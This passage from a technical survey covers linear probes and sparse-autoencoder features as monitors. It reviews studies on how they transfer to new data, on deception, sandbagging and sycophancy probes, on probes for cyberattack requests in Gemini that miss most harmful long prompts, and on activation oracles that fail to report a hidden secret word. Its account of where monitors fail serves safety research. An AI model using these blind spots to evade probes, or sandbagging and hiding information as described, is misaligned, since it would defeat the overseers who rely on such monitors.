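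The third row needs further tests, because the model may represent the concept at another layer or token, or in another direction. Probes trained at other layers and tokens and on reworded text can test for this, as can a direct question. If the model correctly answers "Which fruit is in the salad?", it represents the watermelon somewhere.

A few easier checks don't require labelled examples. With a TopK SAE, one can look at the feature's score before the selection. Zhang and colleagues found that when the main feature for a letter was inactive, its score was usually positive but other features had scored higher. One can also train a second SAE on the same activations. If it has a feature that responds to the same passages as the first SAE's feature and is also active on the salad recipe, the first SAE is probably at fault, because both SAEs receive identical activations from the model. If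 both features are inactive on the recipe, that makes it more likely that the model is at fault, but two SAEs trained in the same way can fail in the same places, especially on rare concepts.

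## Concept probes on new kinds of data and in deployed products

The checks on SAE features described above rely on a linear probe being right, which it usually is on text that resembles its training data. But a watermelon probe trained on recipes may later be used on novels, chat logs or long program files, where its score can be wrong even if the model recognises every watermelon.

Haller and colleagues retrained their probe for misspellings and translations, but a monitor's probe cannot be retrained for each new kind of text, because that text has no labels.

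### Answerable questions

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested transfer with a concept that takes many forms, whether a question can be answered. They used the language model Gemma 2 and five datasets:

| Dataset | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | The passage contains the answer | The passage does not |
| IDK | Singapore reports 16 deaths. Where are the deaths? | A passage mentions an arrest but no place. Where was the arrest? |
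| BoolQ | A yes-or-no question with its own passage | The same kind of question with a passage from a similar item |
| Equations | n = 53, v = 90. What is n / v? | n = 17, u = 38. What is n × t? |
| Celebrities | How old is the actor Gerard Butler? | How old is the "actor" Tania Scott? |

A linear probe trained on 2,000 SQuAD questions was right about 90% of the time on other SQuAD questions. The best single features in a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features, chosen using the same 2,000 questions, were right about 80% of the time.

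Results varied across the other datasets. At the later of the two tested layers, the probe and several features did well on equations, and a few features matched the probe on IDK. On celebrities, the probe did badly and some features did much better. The features did badly on BoolQ. At the earlier layer, nearly everything did worse, and results on celebrities were mostly close to chance.

Part of the problem may be that the datasets use the same label for different concepts. In SQuAD, a question is answerable if the passage contains the answer. In the celebrity dataset, the passage never gives the person's age, so the model has to recognize the person. This is closer to the "known entity" concept from the case studies, and there is no reason to expect a probe that has learned to detect whether the passage contains the answer to detect it.

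The search for features also had a more avoidable failure. At the earlier layer, the SAE had good features for BoolQ, equations and celebrities, but searching on SQuAD didn't pick them out. Combining several of the SQuAD features raised accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets. When Heindrich and colleagues trained on BoolQ instead, transfer could get considerably worse. They suspect that BoolQ's data is lower quality, since its unanswerable questions are all mismatched pairs and a probe may learn to detect only the mismatch.

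### Harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less room to learn accidental patterns. In a 2025 comparison, they tested this by training probes to detect requests with harmful intent. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. The unfamiliar data came from other collections and included harmless tasks involving harmful-looking text, such as listing synonyms for the text's key words.

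The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could fit it and was nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

One cause was that the SAE had lost relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its score was 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts but only 0.002 lower on familiar ones, so testing only on familiar prompts would barely have revealed the problem.

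The SAE did help clean the training data. One of the features that best separated the two collections seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the main comparison. They acknowledge that this favours the linear probe, which would presumably have learned the same shortcuts otherwise. The probe that scored 0.999 was therefore trained on data that had already been checked with an SAE, although simpler checks might have found the same problems.

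### How much the new data differ

Such good transfer is unusual. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five types of probe to detect three behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the type that did best on each new dataset, with its AUROC on held-out data of the training kind for comparison:

| Behaviour | What is different in the new data | Familiar data | New data |
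|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | New scenarios, but again only the instructions differ between honest and deceptive cases | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Deception | The answers themselves differ | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| High-stakes situations | Real conversations instead of single invented prompts | 0.993 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) | Arithmetic instead of geography, translation and similar topics | 0.976 | 0.879 |

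Deception probes kept working when the new data had the same structure as the training data, but lost most of their usefulness when the lie was in the answer rather than the instructions. This pattern is plausible, although the first row covers only 54 examples.

The best way to combine tokens also varied between datasets, so a design chosen on one may not suit another. For detecting high-stakes situations, probes that used every token did best, because the evidence was spread across the conversation. For sycophancy, a probe on the last token did best, because the replies followed a template and differed only near the end, so averaging over tokens diluted the signal.

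Other researchers reached about 0.96 on the data in the second and third rows with 70-billion-parameter models. Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most plausible explanation for the gap. But they cite a measurement in which the same probe's score rose only from 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model to 0.916 on a 70-billion-parameter one, so differences in training probably account for much of the gap.

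### Choosing directions that transfer

A probe that fails on new data may simply be reading the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe on role-play scenarios, again in Llama 3.1 8B, and tested it on reports that conceal insider trading and on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly. They described the activations by the 100 directions in which the role-play data varied most, then tried using only some of these components:

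| Probe | Insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new data, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The probe in the third row needed only about 15 components. Its weights came entirely from role-play data, yet it did nearly as well as a probe trained on the new data. The model therefore still represented the difference between honest and deceptive answers, and most of the original failure came from the probe.

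In practice, nobody has the labels needed for the third row. For the second row, a language model read the role-play examples at both ends of each component and rated how well the contrast between them would carry over to other situations. This closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging, where the result is still poor. Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most heavily did not help. On a third test, the original probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. All these results come from one model and one training dataset.

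*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a direction fails to transfer. If every watermelon sentence in a probe's training data came from a recipe, the probe may have learned to detect recipes. Or the model may represent watermelons in a slightly different direction in French than in English. Looking for a single direction that works everywhere helps with the first problem, but it can discard useful information in the second.

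Their method, CARE, trains on labelled examples from several contexts, such as languages or writing styles, and computes

score = σ(w·h + r_z·h + b).

Here w is a direction shared by all contexts, and r_z is an extra direction for context z, at right angles to w. When the context is unknown, the probe drops the r_z term and uses an offset fitted for w alone. Karlekar and colleagues made the context strongly predictive of the label in the training data, then weakened, removed or reversed that link in the test data. CARE was more accurate than ordinary probes and methods that look for one stable direction. The shared direction also transferred to contexts left out of training. But someone has to sort the training data into contexts first, and those contexts will leave out any difference that nobody thought of.

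The cosine similarity between two probes' directions can be a misleading measure of whether they detect the same thing. In simulations reported in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), it explained between 1% and 55% of the variation in AUROC on new data. A version that accounts for how the activations vary explained at least 96%, and it was also strongly predictive for real truth probes. Calculating this version requires training a second probe on the new data, so it is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

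### Probes trained on a few examples

For rare concepts, researchers may have only a few confirmed examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on 1 to 10 spam emails or dishonest answers. They combined these with either equally few negative examples or many more (1,750 normal emails or 340 honest answers). For the five best types of probe, the larger negative sets raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain was at most 0.007.

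They also had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026, roughly as much as doubling the number of real emails. Ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned GPT-4o-mini's style.

The advantage of extra negatives mostly disappeared on text messages, a different kind of data. With 1 to 10 spam emails in training, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3 percentage points.

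Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model classified correctly and only questions it could answer correctly. This makes sense for testing whether a probe can detect what the model represents. But it also removes the cases that a monitor for misapplied concepts would need to catch, so the results provide little evidence about them.

### Trusting only the strongest scores

If a probe's scores are noisy, a monitor could rely only on the very high ones. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* that this works well for deciding whether a concept is present. They scored each token (a piece of text or a small patch of an image) separately. In a photo of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the patches showing the dog scored fairly high for both "person" and "animal", but only "animal" had a few extremely high scores.

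Most tokens that belong to a concept don't stand out. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of them scored above the top 2% of tokens from inputs without the concept. Goldberg and colleagues therefore count a concept as present if its single highest token score passes a threshold, which they set for each concept using labelled examples. They compared this rule with averaging all tokens, reading the last token, a random token or a summary token, and simply asking the model. The table gives F1 scores for Llama 3.2 11B, a model that handles both images and text:

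| Dataset | Best other method | Highest token |
|---|---|---|
| COCO (photos) | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Pascal (photos) | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| OpenSurfaces (materials in photos) | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| PERSUADE (essays) | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (emotions in text) | 0.35 | 0.45 |

For most concepts, F1 peaked when only the top 5% to 10% of the tokens that belonged to the concept scored above the threshold. A lower threshold detected more of these tokens but also too many from outside the concept.

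Goldberg and colleagues trace the effect to attention heads that both look for a concept and write more of it. In a simplified head of this kind, each token's score s changes to

s_i + λ Σ α_ij s_j,

where the attention weights α_ij are proportional to exp(γ s_i s_j), so a high-scoring token draws mostly on other high-scoring tokens. Take ten tokens, of which one scores 1, one scores 0.5 and the rest score 0. With γ = 2 and λ = 1, these scores become 1.48, 0.79 and 0.15. The gap between the top two grows from 0.5 to 0.70, while the gap below them grows only to 0.64. Repeated over several layers, this pulls the strongest scores away from the rest. After many more layers the advantage would fade, but real models seem to stop before that happens.

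For SAE features, the choice of threshold made little difference, probably because SAE training already removes most weak activations. The thresholds came from examples in the same datasets as the tests, so the results do not show that a threshold chosen on photos would work on drawings. Since the labels record what is in the input, the study does not test whether the model is more often correct when scores are high.

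Relying on the highest score also makes false alarms more likely on long inputs. Suppose one harmless token in a million passes the threshold by chance. A 500-token prompt then has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, while a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance.

### Long inputs and conversations in Gemini

Google DeepMind encountered this problem with its Gemini probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the training prompts were short, while the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

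In a toy example, nearly every token in a long prompt scores −1:

| Long prompt | Average | Highest token | Best window of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: 20 tokens in a row score 5 | −1.0 | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless: a single stray token scores 5 | −1.0 | 5 | −0.4 |

An average barely registers the harmful passage, and the highest token cannot distinguish it from the stray one. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests therefore computes a weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens,

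v̄_t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j,

and uses the highest result. Here v_j is a token's score and α_j is its learned weight.

For real prompts, the table gives the percentages of harmful requests missed and of harmless ones flagged:

| Classifier | Misses, short | Misses, long | False alarms, long | Misses, several turns | False alarms, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
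| Attention probe (weighted average of all tokens) | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| Highest tokens | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| Best window of ten | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 19.7 |

The attention probe appears to work well on short prompts, and the same type of probe ranked first on a set of academic benchmarks that did not test a shift to longer prompts. But it misses seven out of eight harmful requests in long prompts, which those tests could not show. The problem is in the probe, because the same design worked once it was trained on long prompts. However, that training cost 22 times as much, and the window design performed nearly as well without it.

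Multi-turn conversations remained difficult to classify. The harmless ones also dealt with cybersecurity, and the harmful ones became clearly harmful only gradually. One linear probe with a moving average missed 5% of the harmful conversations but flagged 75% of the harmless ones. The training data contained only 41 harmful conversations, so more examples might help. The false-alarm rates are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set had only 61 harmless conversations, so these rates are rough.

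These rates depend on the threshold Kramár and colleagues set. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss because real attacks are rare. The window probe's weighted error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because the model has already computed the activations. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini products, but the published rates come from prepared test sets, not the deployed system.

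### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

Kramár and colleagues also tested sending the probe's uncertain cases to Flash. The combined system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. Flash classifies prompts with scores in between.

When about 8% of prompts were passed on to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A combination could also beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of having Flash read every prompt. Passing on more prompts than the best amount increased the error again, so the probe's extreme scores were more reliable than Flash's judgement on the same prompts. This is fairly direct evidence that the strength of a probe's score can help indicate when to trust it.

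The size of the gain is uncertain. Most of the error ranges overlap, and Kramár and colleagues chose the best thresholds using the test data, which makes the combination look slightly better than it would on new prompts. The combination also cannot correct the probe's confident mistakes. If a probe gives a harmful request a very low score because the prompt is long, the system never sends the request to Flash. Deferral therefore works only if the probe's scores on new data are still uncertain where it is likely to be wrong, so a probe has to pass a test on new kinds of data before its uncertainty is of much use.

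### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words rather than with a score. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues report in *Activation Oracles* (2025) that their oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that asking an oracle to state its confidence helps little. An oracle may also answer correctly by reconstructing the input text from the activations, which makes oracles hard to evaluate, according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles can fail to report particular concepts. They trained copies of the model Qwen3-8B to give clues to a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. An oracle trained on the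 original model's activations named the exact word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word and to 35% for those trained on a copy with the same word. A linear probe could still detect the word inside the oracles well above chance, so they had the information but did not report it. The study covers five words and one model, and the differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse to reveal the word.
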